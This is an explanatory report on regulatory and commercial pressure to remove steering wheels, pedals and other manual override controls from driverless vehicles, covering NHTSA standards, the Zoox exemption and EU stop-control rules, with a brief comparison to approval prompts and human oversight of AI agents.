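# Commercial pressure to remove manual override controls from autonomous products

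## Driverless cars and the rules written for human drivers

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so its passengers cannot drive it. Claims Journal (2025) compares it to a shuttle, with four seats that face inward. At the end of July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, cleared Zoox to deploy up to 5,000 of these vehicles over two years. Zoox then had 105, all in a demonstration fleet, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

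In a self-driving car, a steering wheel or brake pedal is a manual override, a control that lets a person countermand or take over what an automated product is doing. General Motors and Tesla have designed cars without these controls. Software companies face a related choice with AI agents, products that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. The companies must decide whether an agent asks its user before it acts.

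Companies may justify leaving out manual controls on several grounds, including equal safety, rules that no longer apply, needless cost, human error and inconvenience. US law makes a car manufacturer commit to a reason, because a rule requires a brake pedal and each way of getting past that rule rests on a different claim.

### Who or what is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives and must watch the road throughout, however much the car helps. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), an early request for comments on changing the rules, follows SAE in defining an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis.

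A Level 3 system can hand the driving back to a person, who must sit ready behind working controls. At Level 4, if the ADS cannot continue a trip, it must itself bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as a halt at the roadside. A Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its developer built it, which may include particular streets, times of day, weather or kinds of traffic. Level 5 removes these limits. A car without controls makes sense only at Level 4 or 5, because a Level 3 system needs someone to take over.

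Two kinds of vehicle can run at those levels. In a driverless-only vehicle, which NHTSA calls an ADS-DV, the ADS drives every trip. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) defines a dual-mode vehicle as one in which either the ADS or a conventional driver can drive a complete trip.

Some "driverless-only" vehicles have controls for a human driver. The current regulatory term for this equipment is "manually operated driving controls". A vehicle with none has no steering wheel, gas pedal or brake pedal, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

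### What federal law checks, and what it leaves to the states

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for new vehicles. Standards in the 100 series aim to prevent crashes and cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Those in the 200 series protect people in a crash. With few exceptions, a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle that fails any applicable standard, as the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) sets out.

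Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle complies, and no official approves the design beforehand. The manufacturer must exercise reasonable care, and it may not certify a vehicle if it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. It need not run the tests described in the standards, but NHTSA runs them afterwards on new cars that it buys from dealers. The agency can also act when a vehicle meets every standard but still proves dangerous. In a June 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA promises to keep using its defect powers to investigate unsafe ADS behavior and oversee recalls.

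None of the standards covers how well an ADS drives. NHTSA acknowledged this when it granted the Zoox exemption, and added that it had no authority to require a higher level of safety performance in an exemption decision. Writing a standard for driving performance is difficult partly because the Act requires standards to be objective, meaning that the same test under the same conditions must give the same result. Stopping distance is much easier to test this way than judgment in traffic. NHTSA is now funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on the first performance standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

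Safety groups think this is the wrong order. Cathy Chase, who heads the group that Axios calls Advocates for Highway Safety, told the outlet that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. Federal law has a detailed requirement for the pedal but none for how well an automated system must drive. That gap alone doesn't support Chase's claim, because a missing standard is not evidence about crashes.

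NHTSA regulates vehicles, while states license drivers, write traffic law and regulate how vehicles operate on their roads, so a company with federal clearance may still be unable to start service. Zoox's federal exemption, for example, lets it charge passengers only if state and local authorities also approve (Carrier Management, 2026).

The federal standards affect some designs much more than others. They do not prohibit an ADS, and NHTSA wrote in 2019 that they pose no testing or certification problem for an automated vehicle that keeps its manual controls and conventional seating and otherwise performs as required. The current fleet of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, keeps those controls. Zoox needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not because its vehicles lack a steering wheel and pedals, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox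 gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. A company can therefore deploy driverless cars today without raising an issue under the federal rules on controls, but it needs a legal argument to remove the controls.

A company also cannot certify a car with its pedals in place and then remove them. The Act forbids manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, with narrow exceptions such as testing during repair.

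### Which standards presuppose a driver

NHTSA found three kinds of obstacle in the crash-avoidance standards. Some standards explicitly require a manual control. Others require only a level of performance, but NHTSA's test for it uses a manual control. The third obstacle is terminology. The regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system, so the word has no meaning in a car without one.

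The brake rule is the clearest example of a required control. eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, as in force in August 2026, requires a foot control for the service brakes (those used in normal driving) and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA's 2019 analysis identified three reasons for the foot control. It lets drivers brake while keeping the best possible control of the steering, it puts the brake where every driver expects it, and it lets them press harder than they could by hand, although power brakes have made that less important.

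Other standards concern equipment that helps a person see or read something. NHTSA (2026), in a proposal on windshield defrosters and wipers, describes them as systems that provide visibility for a human driver. The National Law Review reports that FMVSS 110 puts the tire information placard on the "driver's side", and that NHTSA has had to propose new wording for cars without one.

| Standard | Subject | Where it assumes a human driver |
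|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102 | Gear shifting | Gear display for the person driving |
| FMVSS 103 and 104 | Defrosting and wipers | A clear view for the person driving |
| FMVSS 108 | Lights | Controls for turn signals, hazard flashers and headlamp beams |
| FMVSS 110 | Tire placard | Position on the "driver's side" |
| FMVSS 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors and rearview display |
| FMVSS 114 | Theft and rollaway prevention | Pressing the brake pedal |
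| FMVSS 126 | Electronic stability control | A test machine that turns the steering wheel |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes on cars and light trucks | Foot control for the service brakes; hand or foot control for the parking brake |
| FMVSS 138 | Tire pressure monitoring | A test drive on public roads |
| 200 series | Occupant protection | Terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", until a 2022 amendment |

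The standards for heavy vehicles contain similar provisions. Some of the required equipment also has uses beyond its original purpose. Passengers in a parked car, for example, use the outside mirrors to check whether it is safe to get out. NHTSA said in 2019 that it would have to weigh such uses before dropping a requirement.

The table's list of required equipment does not include an accelerator pedal or a steering wheel. According to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, NHTSA confirmed to the magazine that no standard requires an accelerator pedal. The steering wheel's status is less clear. None of the crash-avoidance provisions that NHTSA listed in 2019 as requiring a manual control calls for a steering wheel. The agency also said that it had not written FMVSS 126, the stability-control standard, to require one, but had assumed that every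 car would have a wheel for the agency's test machine to turn. Press reports nevertheless often treat the wheel as compulsory. In *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, DeMattia wrote in July 2026 that federal regulations require robotaxis to have traditional controls, including a steering wheel.

NHTSA could not run the stability test on a car without a steering wheel, and the manufacturer could not know how the agency would judge the car. In a 2016 reply to Google, which was then planning a car without controls, NHTSA said that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle that could not go through the tests in the standards. On that reading, a test that needs a wheel has much the same effect as a rule that requires one. The occupant-protection standards also implied a need for manual controls before they were amended, and NHTSA said in 2022 that the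 change would spare manufacturers from fitting redundant ones to comply. The wheel therefore seems to be a practical requirement that grew out of tests and definitions, whereas the standards explicitly require a brake pedal. This difference matters to any company arguing that a rule does not apply to its car.

### Three legal routes to a car without controls

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption from the rules written for human drivers, self-certify the car on the ground that those rules do not apply to it, or wait for NHTSA to amend them.

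**Exemption.** Part 555 of the federal transport regulations lets NHTSA permit the sale of a limited number of vehicles that do not meet some standards. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four bases for an application:

- Substantial economic hardship. Only a manufacturer that built fewer than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year of production can use this, and it must have tried in good faith to comply. The exemption can last three years.
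- Development or field evaluation of a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard it departs from.
- Development or field evaluation of a low-emission vehicle, provided that the exemption does not reduce safety unreasonably.
- Equal overall safety. The manufacturer must show in detail that the exempt vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

An exemption on any basis other than hardship lasts at most two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards on the basis of equal overall safety.

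An applicant must meet one of the four tests, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and fits the aims of the Act. The agency publishes the application, takes public comments and gives its reasons for granting or refusing it. It can attach conditions, which apply to each vehicle for life, even after permission to build more expires. Under its newer approach, it puts operating conditions into separate authorizations that it can revise as the ADS changes, for instance to add a city. It can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that a company obtained with false information, and anyone may petition it to do so.

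The main complaint about the Part 555 exemption process used to be that it was slow. NHTSA (2025) admitted in a letter that the process, which it had designed for traditional vehicles, had led to long processing times for automated ones, and it promised most decisions "within months rather than years". Zoox waited a little over eleven months. The annual cap on exempt vehicles may be harder to resolve. Claims Journal puts Zoox's eventual output at 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times what an exemption allows. Part 555 can support a first commercial fleet, but it is poorly suited to a mass-market car.

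Instead of seeking an exemption, a manufacturer can self-certify a car without controls as compliant, reasoning that rules about a driver's equipment do not apply to a car without a driver. This route has no annual cap or public comment period, and the company does not need NHTSA's agreement before it starts selling. Any challenge comes after the cars are on the road. Axios expected Tesla to take this route with its Cybercab, for which the company had not sought an exemption as of August 2026.

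How far this reasoning applies depends on the wording of each standard. In its 2016 reply to Google, NHTSA accepted that the ADS could count as the "driver" for some purposes, but warned that this "does not end the inquiry" and said that the foot-brake requirement would need a formal change to the rule. It is much harder to interpret "foot control" as including a control operated without a foot than to interpret "driver" as including a computer.

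NHTSA can amend a standard after publishing a proposal and taking comments. An amendment has no cap or expiry date and is open to every manufacturer. In 2019 the agency set out four options for a required control: keep it in all vehicles, drop it from all, drop it only from driverless-only vehicles without manual controls, or give those vehicles a different requirement that serves the same function. The choice was supposed to depend on whether the control is still necessary for safety, and in which vehicles.

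NHTSA amended the occupant-protection standards in 2022 and in 2026 proposed changes to several crash-avoidance standards, including the one for brakes. It says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once this work is complete. The brake proposal would remove the brake pedal requirement only for vehicles without manually operated driving controls. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. Dual-mode cars, which a person can also drive, would have to keep the pedal.

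## Override, fallback and stop: what a manual control is for

A steering wheel can have several uses in a car with an ADS. It is an operating control when a person drives, and a manual override if a person turns it while the ADS is driving. A Level 3 system needs it for fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. A firefighter may need it to move a stopped robotaxi out of the way. A company that leaves out the wheel removes all these uses, though its reason for doing so may apply to only one of them.

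### Five functions of a control

A control on an automated product may let someone operate the product, take over when it fails, stop it, recover it afterward or approve an action beforehand. These functions require very different things from the user.

| Function | Who can hold it | What that person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Driver; software user doing the task by hand | The whole situation, all the time | Less than a second to a few seconds in traffic |
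| Fallback | Standby driver in a Level 3 car; software user who finishes a failed task | That the automation has handed over, and what is going on around it | Seconds in traffic |
| Stop | Passenger, remote worker, bystander, software user | That carrying on is dangerous | Seconds in traffic; often longer for trouble inside the cabin |
| Recovery | Emergency responder, technician, remote worker, software user | Why the product stopped or erred, and whether it is safe to move or restore it | Usually minutes |
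| Approval | Operator aboard or at a distance, software user | What the proposed action will do | As long as the product can safely wait |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists steering, braking, watching the road and planning maneuvers as parts of the driving task, but not choosing the destination. A passenger who picks a new destination mid-trip therefore directs the car without overriding the automated driving system. To override it, someone must notice a driving error and correct it before it causes harm. The argument that manual controls should be removed because of human error depends on how often people succeed in doing this.

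At Level 3, fallback relies on a standby driver, whom the SAE and ISO definitions call a "fallback-ready user", according to *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021), a white paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells. At Level 4, the ADS performs the fallback itself. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for this automated response, calls it a minimal risk maneuver. The two simplest types are a straight stop and a stop within the lane, so a car can complete its fallback correctly and still be standing in traffic. By definition, a Level 4 car needs no steering wheel for fallback, but the definition is not evidence that a particular ADS can perform it.

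A stop control requires much less knowledge. A passenger who smells smoke can press a button without knowing how to steer, and someone outside the vehicle can press one too. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) is a design study for a depot where vehicles drive themselves. The design places physical buttons where workers walk, and pressing one stops every vehicle within 10 meters. The depot's operator can also stop any vehicle from a dashboard. The study lists an unavailable emergency stop as a separate hazard, alongside loss of braking.

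Stop controls also differ in what has to be working for them to succeed. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small research vehicle with two kinds of stop. The experimenter holds a trigger, and letting go of it makes a relay cut power to the drive motor without going through any software, so this stop still works if the software has failed. A separate emergency stop sends a signal through the software. This allows a smoother halt, but only while the vehicle's low-level systems still work.

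Stopping may create a new problem, so recovery needs its own category. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a driverless car stalled in the road after a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it away by hand. The car had not hit anything, and a stop button would have been useless because the responders needed to move a car that had already stopped. The steering wheel served as a recovery control, whatever its designers had kept it for. A car without a steering wheel needs some other way to be moved that responders can find and use.

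Rules for how an automated car stops do not necessarily cover how it restarts. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how cars leave the minimal risk condition, cites a draft ISO standard for stops on the road shoulder. The standard covers the maneuver from start to finish, but a restart comes after that. The EU's approval rules, however, allow a car to leave the minimal risk condition only after the automated driving system's self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

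An AI agent may show its user an approval prompt, a request to allow an action before the agent takes it. Similarly, the EU rules let an operator confirm a maneuver that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is standing still. Approval works there because the car can wait. At 50 km/h (31 mph), a car covers about 14 meters every second, far too fast for a person to approve each movement. An agent about to send an email can usually wait without danger, although waiting delays the task.

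### Removing a control, moving it, hiding it or switching it off

A control may be removed from the user's reach while its function remains available elsewhere. The function is lost only when nobody can perform it. Telling which has happened requires knowing who could do what before the change, who can do it now, and how fast.

The EU's approval rules allow several functions to move to an operator aboard the vehicle or a "remote intervention operator" elsewhere, but only the ADS may drive. Either operator can request a stop and then ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h (about 4 mph). If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must have an audiovisual link to call that person, and cameras must show the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings. These requirements make up for only part of what is lost when the operator is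 not aboard, because a remote worker cannot smell smoke and can act only while the connection holds.

British railways long ago moved the decision to stop a train from passengers to drivers. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of ways to interrupt machines and AI agents, describes a 1933 alarm handle with instructions to pull it to stop the train and a £5 penalty for improper use. Under the later arrangement, when a passenger uses the alarm between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

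This makes sense for safety, because the driver is likely to know more about the line ahead. But it works only if the rest of the system responds. *The Law of Stop* also recounts an incident in which passengers used the alarm properly and the stop mechanism worked, but nobody told them the alarm had been received and the doors did not open. A robotaxi has no driver to make an announcement, so its designers must provide both the acknowledgment and the way out. The EU approval rules require automatic doors to unlock in an emergency when it is safe, and passengers must have a way to leave a stationary vehicle.

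A control can also be present but hidden. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that vehicles run by Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had an SOS button in an inconspicuous place above the front passenger seat, with no explanation that the researchers could find in the vehicle. One participant, who also had not found an emergency button, complained that the ride began without any introduction to emergency procedures. Such a button may be little better than none for a rider who has only seconds to act, though a company could truthfully list it as a safety feature.

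Software makes it easy to leave a control in place but switch it off by default. A company may ship an AI agent with approval prompts that users have to turn on, so those who do not know about the setting lose the function. In cars, software can also determine what a physical control does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. In one of its tests, a person inside intervenes using the driving controls, and the automated driving system then continues according to the manufacturer's declared strategy. Another test checks that someone outside can override the system or switch it off. Buyers of such a car cannot tell what a wheel or pedal will do just by seeing that it is there.

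Some controls are much easier to restore than others. A software update can bring back an approval prompt, add an on-screen stop button or reactivate a steering wheel that software had disabled. Adding a steering wheel to a car built without one takes new parts, and probably new crash tests and certification. A company that is unsure how often people will need a control therefore has a reason to disable it first and remove the hardware later, although it must pay for the unused hardware in the meantime.

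Because software is easy to change, a company can also remove a control after regulators and buyers have examined the product, and the change is harder to notice than a missing pedal. EU law is meant to make such changes traceable. The approval rules for driverless vehicles require an identification number for software relevant to the approval, and the EU's machinery law, discussed below, requires a log of safety-software versions that lasts five years after each upload.

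### Five hard cases

A brake pedal within a passenger's reach is a partial override. It lets the passenger slow or stop the car but not steer it, and the passenger has no duty to watch the road. In its account of NHTSA's 2026 brake proposal, Crowell & Moring warns that a passenger could press such a pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the ADS. The proposal keeps the term "service brake control" for a car without a driver, but there it means the part that turns the ADS's electronic command into braking force, which no occupant can use. NHTSA would also require on-board systems to control the braking, so a manufacturer could not replace the pedal with a system that sends braking commands only from outside the car.

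**A "pull over" button** is a stop control. The passenger decides to end the trip, and the ADS steers, brakes and chooses where to stop. The EU approval rules in effect require such a button, because passengers must have a means of requesting a minimal risk maneuver. The ADS must aim to stop in the safest possible place and, unless there is a severe failure, to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The car therefore does not have to stop at once, and a passenger who expects it to may think the button has failed. A quick acknowledgment would help, as with the railway alarm.

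A steering wheel can't serve as an override during a trip if nobody sits behind it, as when riders sit in the back of Waymo's current cars. Staff can still use it to drive the car, and responders can use it to move the car. The wheel may also create a risk if someone does sit behind it. NHTSA once proposed that a car should not move in ADS mode with a child in the driver's seat, because manufacturers optimize the air bag and steering column there for adults. It left the requirement out of its 2022 rule and said it wanted to know more about the relative risk. In the same discussion, the agency noted that driving controls might be available but not functional while the ADS drives.

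**A stowable wheel** folds away while the ADS drives. Under the EU approval rules, it would normally make the car a dual-mode vehicle, which may switch between automated and manual driving only while stationary. The owner could drive some trips manually and move the car after it stops, but could not use the wheel to override the ADS if it made an error at 50 km/h.

A car without a conventional steering wheel can still have a manual means of recovery. The EU rules allow manual driving at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or after a minimal risk maneuver, and a vehicle that can be driven manually only within that limit does not count as dual-mode. The person in control may stand outside and use a remote control, within 10 meters of the vehicle and with a direct line of sight to it. A remote control could meet a responder's need in a case like Austin's if the responder has it and knows how to use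 it.

The elevator attendant's lever is the most familiar example of a manual control that the public stopped missing. Attendants used it to move the car and line it up with each floor. Automatic elevators took over that work but left passengers with a choice of floor, a button to hold the door and a way to call for help. This is a fair precedent for removing the controls that operate a robotaxi. It is a weaker precedent for neglecting stops and recovery, because a stopped robotaxi may block a street, while a stopped elevator stays in its own shaft.

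### When the law requires a stop

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027, sets a general test for leaving an emergency stop out of a machine. Machinery must have an ordinary control that brings it safely to a complete stop. It must also have at least one emergency stop device, with two exceptions. The first, for portable hand-held and hand-guided machinery, does not apply to cars. The second covers machinery in which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk", because it would not reduce the stopping time or would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk.

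The designer therefore has to assess how an emergency stop would change a particular risk. Inconvenience and cost are not grounds for leaving it out. Neither is good automatic protection, because the emergency stop is supposed to back up other safeguards and never to replace them.

The regulation also requires that people be able to identify the device, see it and reach it quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks, and it must be available in every operating mode. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, adds that a single human action should trigger the stop. It permits either an immediate power cut or a controlled stop followed by a power cut, much like the two stops on OpenPodcar2.

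The machinery regulation excludes motor vehicles, so it is only an analogy for robotaxis. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles have a similar effect. They require a way for occupants to request a stop but impose no general duty to give them a steering wheel or brake pedal.

International rules for driverless cars are close to taking effect. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two instruments with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. They set common safety requirements for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and a shared method of validating them, as *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for approvals that participating countries recognize mutually. A parallel global technical regulation lets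 countries use self-certification, as the United States does. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of Regulation 185 on July 30, and they have until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do.

Under these rules, whether an occupant needs driving controls depends on the kind of automation. One class of ADS feature, ADSF-1, needs a fallback user, who needs controls to take over driving. The system must check that this person is ready before handing over, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if the person does not respond. The other class, ADSF-2, works without a fallback user, so this reason for fitting controls does not apply.

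People outside the car may still have to direct it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, carries a British proposal from April 2026 on how to explain the duty to follow instructions from road safety agents, such as to pull over or move out of the way. Under the proposed wording, a manufacturer could rely on remote intervention or let the agent drive, so a working steering wheel would be one way to comply.

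For AI software, the closest equivalent is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article does not generally require them to approve each action in advance, so an AI agent that asks for no permission could comply if its overseers can understand what it is doing and intervene effectively.

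Article 14 covers only some systems and does not apply yet. It covers an agent that screens job applicants, for example, but not every agent that writes code or books travel. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

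### The machinery test on a robotaxi

Suppose the machinery test did apply to a robotaxi whose maker wanted to leave out both the brake pedal and the stop button. The result could differ for each control, because they deal with different risks.

The pedal's main use would be to avoid a crash. If a pedestrian steps out and the ADS detects the danger, it starts braking. A passenger who looks up and presses the pedal a second later does not reduce the stopping time. At 50 km/h, a car that waited for that passenger would travel another 14 meters before it began to slow down. For hazards that the ADS detects promptly, the pedal fits the exception and the maker may leave it out.

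The answer changes if the ADS misses the pedestrian, because an attentive passenger with a pedal could stop a car that would otherwise have kept going. The maker has to weigh this benefit against the times when a passenger brakes for no good reason and a vehicle behind runs into the car. The machinery regulation requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks and that hazardous controls respond only to deliberate action. A pedal on the floor of a passenger cabin meets both requirements poorly, since a bag or a child's foot could press it. In a cabin like Zoox's, with seats that face inward, it is also unclear which passenger should have the pedal.

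The stop button mainly addresses risks that road sensors may not detect, such as smoke in the cabin, a sudden illness or a threatening fellow passenger. Without a button or some other way to request a stop, the car might continue for the rest of the trip instead of stopping as soon as the ADS can find a safe place. Braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 meters, plus the time the ADS needs to reach that place. The button can also trigger measures suited to the danger, such as unlocking the doors or calling a remote operator. Because it reduces both the time to stop and the risk, the exception does not apply and the button must be kept.

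Mistaken presses are also less dangerous with a button than with a pedal, because the ADS still chooses where to stop and how hard to brake. But a prank could leave passengers in a bad place.

If the button only sends a request to the ADS, it may do nothing when the ADS has failed, which is when passengers could need it most. A designer could connect the button to a separate braking circuit, but the car would then stop wherever it was, perhaps on a railroad crossing. OpenPodcar2 has both kinds of stop, and a robotaxi could too. An independent stop does not have to be a pedal, so a failed ADS is a better argument for a second button or circuit than for a brake pedal. The remaining case for the pedal depends on a passenger noticing a mistake that the ADS has missed and braking in time and by the right amount.

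## Equal overall safety: the exemption petitions

A company that seeks an exemption based on equal safety must show that its vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that meets every standard. It does not have to prove that a brake pedal would be useless to passengers, because it can make up elsewhere for any protection lost with the pedal. Between 2018 and 2025, GM, Nuro, Ford and Zoox filed five petitions for vehicles that departed from rules written for human drivers. NHTSA granted two of them, one for a delivery vehicle that carries no people and the other for Zoox's robotaxi.

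### The argument the law requires

Zoox applied under 49 U.S.C. 30113, the Safety Act's exemption provision, and 49 CFR 555.6(d), which lists the evidence to submit. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), a request for public comments on the application, sets out the legal test. An applicant has to show that its vehicle provides equal overall safety, that an exemption is in the public interest, and that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling such a vehicle.

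Under NHTSA's interim guidance, an applicant describes how its vehicle differs from a compliant one, reports tests that show how far it falls short of the standard, and lists protective features that no standard requires. A company could cite extra air bags to offset a missing mirror, but the guidance gives no method for weighing one against the other. MEMA (2026), the trade association for vehicle suppliers, supported Zoox's application but asked NHTSA to explain how it judges equivalence for unconventional vehicles and to use transparent, objective criteria.

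Under the guidance, a manufacturer need only state that compliance would prevent a sale and explain where the vehicle departs from the standards and why it is still as safe. The guidance also counts running a paid fleet as a sale, which helps Zoox because the company keeps its vehicles. But the standards only prevent Zoox from selling rides in the vehicle it chose to design, and it could still sell rides in a robotaxi with a brake pedal, as Waymo does.

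The Transportation Trades Department's *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), a letter from a federation of US transport unions, quotes earlier NHTSA guidance that general exemptions are "not a device to excuse non-compliance" merely because compliance would be inconvenient or would conflict with a manufacturer's preferred design. The objection has force because, if NHTSA takes the design as given, compliance always prevents the sale of that design, whether the manufacturer chose it out of preference or engineering necessity. The case for an exemption then depends almost entirely on the safety finding.

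An applicant on the equal-safety ground also doesn't have to give NHTSA the evidence required from a company that pleads economic hardship: an itemized estimate of the cost of compliance, three years of accounts and its reasons for rejecting compliant designs. Because Zoox chose the equal-safety ground, the record can show that NHTSA found the vehicle safe enough without a pedal, but not whether Zoox would have kept the pedal if it had cost nothing.

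### The petitions before Zoox's

| Petition | Vehicle | Departure from the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, January 2018 | Electric car based on the Chevrolet Bolt | No steering wheel or pedals; parts of 16 standards | GM withdrew it in 2020 |
| Nuro, October 2018 | Low-speed delivery vehicle | No mirrors or conventional windshield; a different rearview camera arrangement | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 |
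| Ford, July 2021 | Hybrid car with an ADS | Driving controls inactive while the ADS drives | NHTSA never granted it |
| GM and Cruise, February 2022 | Origin robotaxi | No steering wheel or pedals | GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, before a decision |
| Zoox, August 2025 | Robotaxi with inward-facing seats | No steering wheel, pedals or mirrors; parts of eight standards | NHTSA granted it in July 2026 |

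In its first petition, GM proposed to serve the purpose of each standard by other means where it could not meet the wording. For example, it planned to give the left front seat a passenger-style air bag instead of the usual one in the steering wheel. A crash test can check whether such a substitute works, but no comparable test existed for the larger change, replacing the driver with an ADS. NHTSA took fourteen months to publish the petition for comment, and GM withdrew it as Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, turned to the Origin.

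Nuro applied under the ground for low-emission vehicles, which has a looser safety test. It had the easiest safety case of the five. Its vehicle traveled at up to 25 mph (40 km/h) and carried groceries and other goods, so a windshield would have protected nobody inside. Nuro proposed a front panel that would absorb energy if the vehicle struck a pedestrian, and said that leaving off the mirrors would let it round the vehicle's edges. It was arguing that removing the equipment would improve safety, not just that it would do no harm. The decision was a poor precedent for robotaxis because the standard for low-speed vehicles does not require a brake pedal, and Nuro's vehicle had no passenger who might have pressed one. NHTSA is now reviewing a similar application from Robomart, which also makes low-speed vehicles that drive themselves with nobody aboard.

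Ford wanted to keep the driving controls but deactivate them whenever the ADS drove. It argued that active controls would create an unacceptable safety risk when nobody aboard was supposed to be driving. This is a direct argument against an override, but it doesn't require removing the steering wheel. Argo AI, which was developing the driving system for Ford, shut down in October 2022.

The Origin petition had been pending for 29 months when Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told shareholders that Cruise would instead use a new version of the Bolt, a conventional car. She cited the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design and the Bolt's much lower cost per vehicle. Cruise also had more urgent troubles. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and California had suspended its permits.

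Nuro and Ford gave safety reasons for the change itself, while GM offered its replacement air bag to show that a design it had already chosen need not make passengers less safe. Better access to transport is a good reason for driverless service but a weaker one for removing the controls, because a blind passenger can already ride alone in a Waymo car with a steering wheel. It is a stronger reason if removing the driver's seat makes room for a wheelchair, as Cruise planned for one version of the Origin.

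According to NHTSA's summary of Zoox's application, the vehicle lacks the pedal because Zoox designed it on the basis that no human would ever drive it. That explains why the pedal would have no regular user, but Zoox needed other evidence to show that the vehicle is as safe without it.

### What Zoox requested and received

Zoox had originally certified its vehicles as compliant, but NHTSA inspectors reported several apparent violations in December 2024. The company then sought an exemption for demonstrations, which it received on August 4, 2025. It applied for the commercial exemption on August 22.

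NHTSA requested more information about the vehicle, the ADS and how Zoox would operate it. By the end of January 2026, the company had answered and added documents including an owner's manual, a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. The agency opened a 30-day comment period in March. Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of the material confidential, so commenters worked from redacted copies.

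NHTSA's July decision (2026) exempted Zoox from certain requirements in eight standards, from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. It was the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual driving controls, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson.

Four of the standards concern the driver's view: FMVSS 103 on defrosting, 104 on wipers, 111 on mirrors and rearview displays, and 205 on window glass. The case for an exemption is strong here, because a clear windshield doesn't prevent crashes if the person behind it isn't driving. But rain or dirt on a camera can hide the road from an ADS much as it hides the road from a person. The wiper standard doesn't require clean sensors, so even if Zoox had fitted wipers and complied, this risk would have gone untested.

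FMVSS 108 on lights and FMVSS 135 on brakes raise a different issue, because the equipment is still needed and only the way it is controlled changes. Other drivers need turn signals and passengers need brakes, whether a person or a computer operates them. If a vehicle has no brake pedal, NHTSA's testers can have the ADS brake and measure the stopping distance. Axios uses stopping distance as its example of what an exemption decision properly covers.

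The last two standards, FMVSS 201 and 208, protect occupants in a crash, but the exemptions from them probably concern only the sun visor and the label that normally goes on it, not whether passengers have air bags. NHTSA describes its planned amendments to these two standards as dealing with sun visors and warning labels, and Zoox's supporting documents include an air bag label.

### Support and opposition

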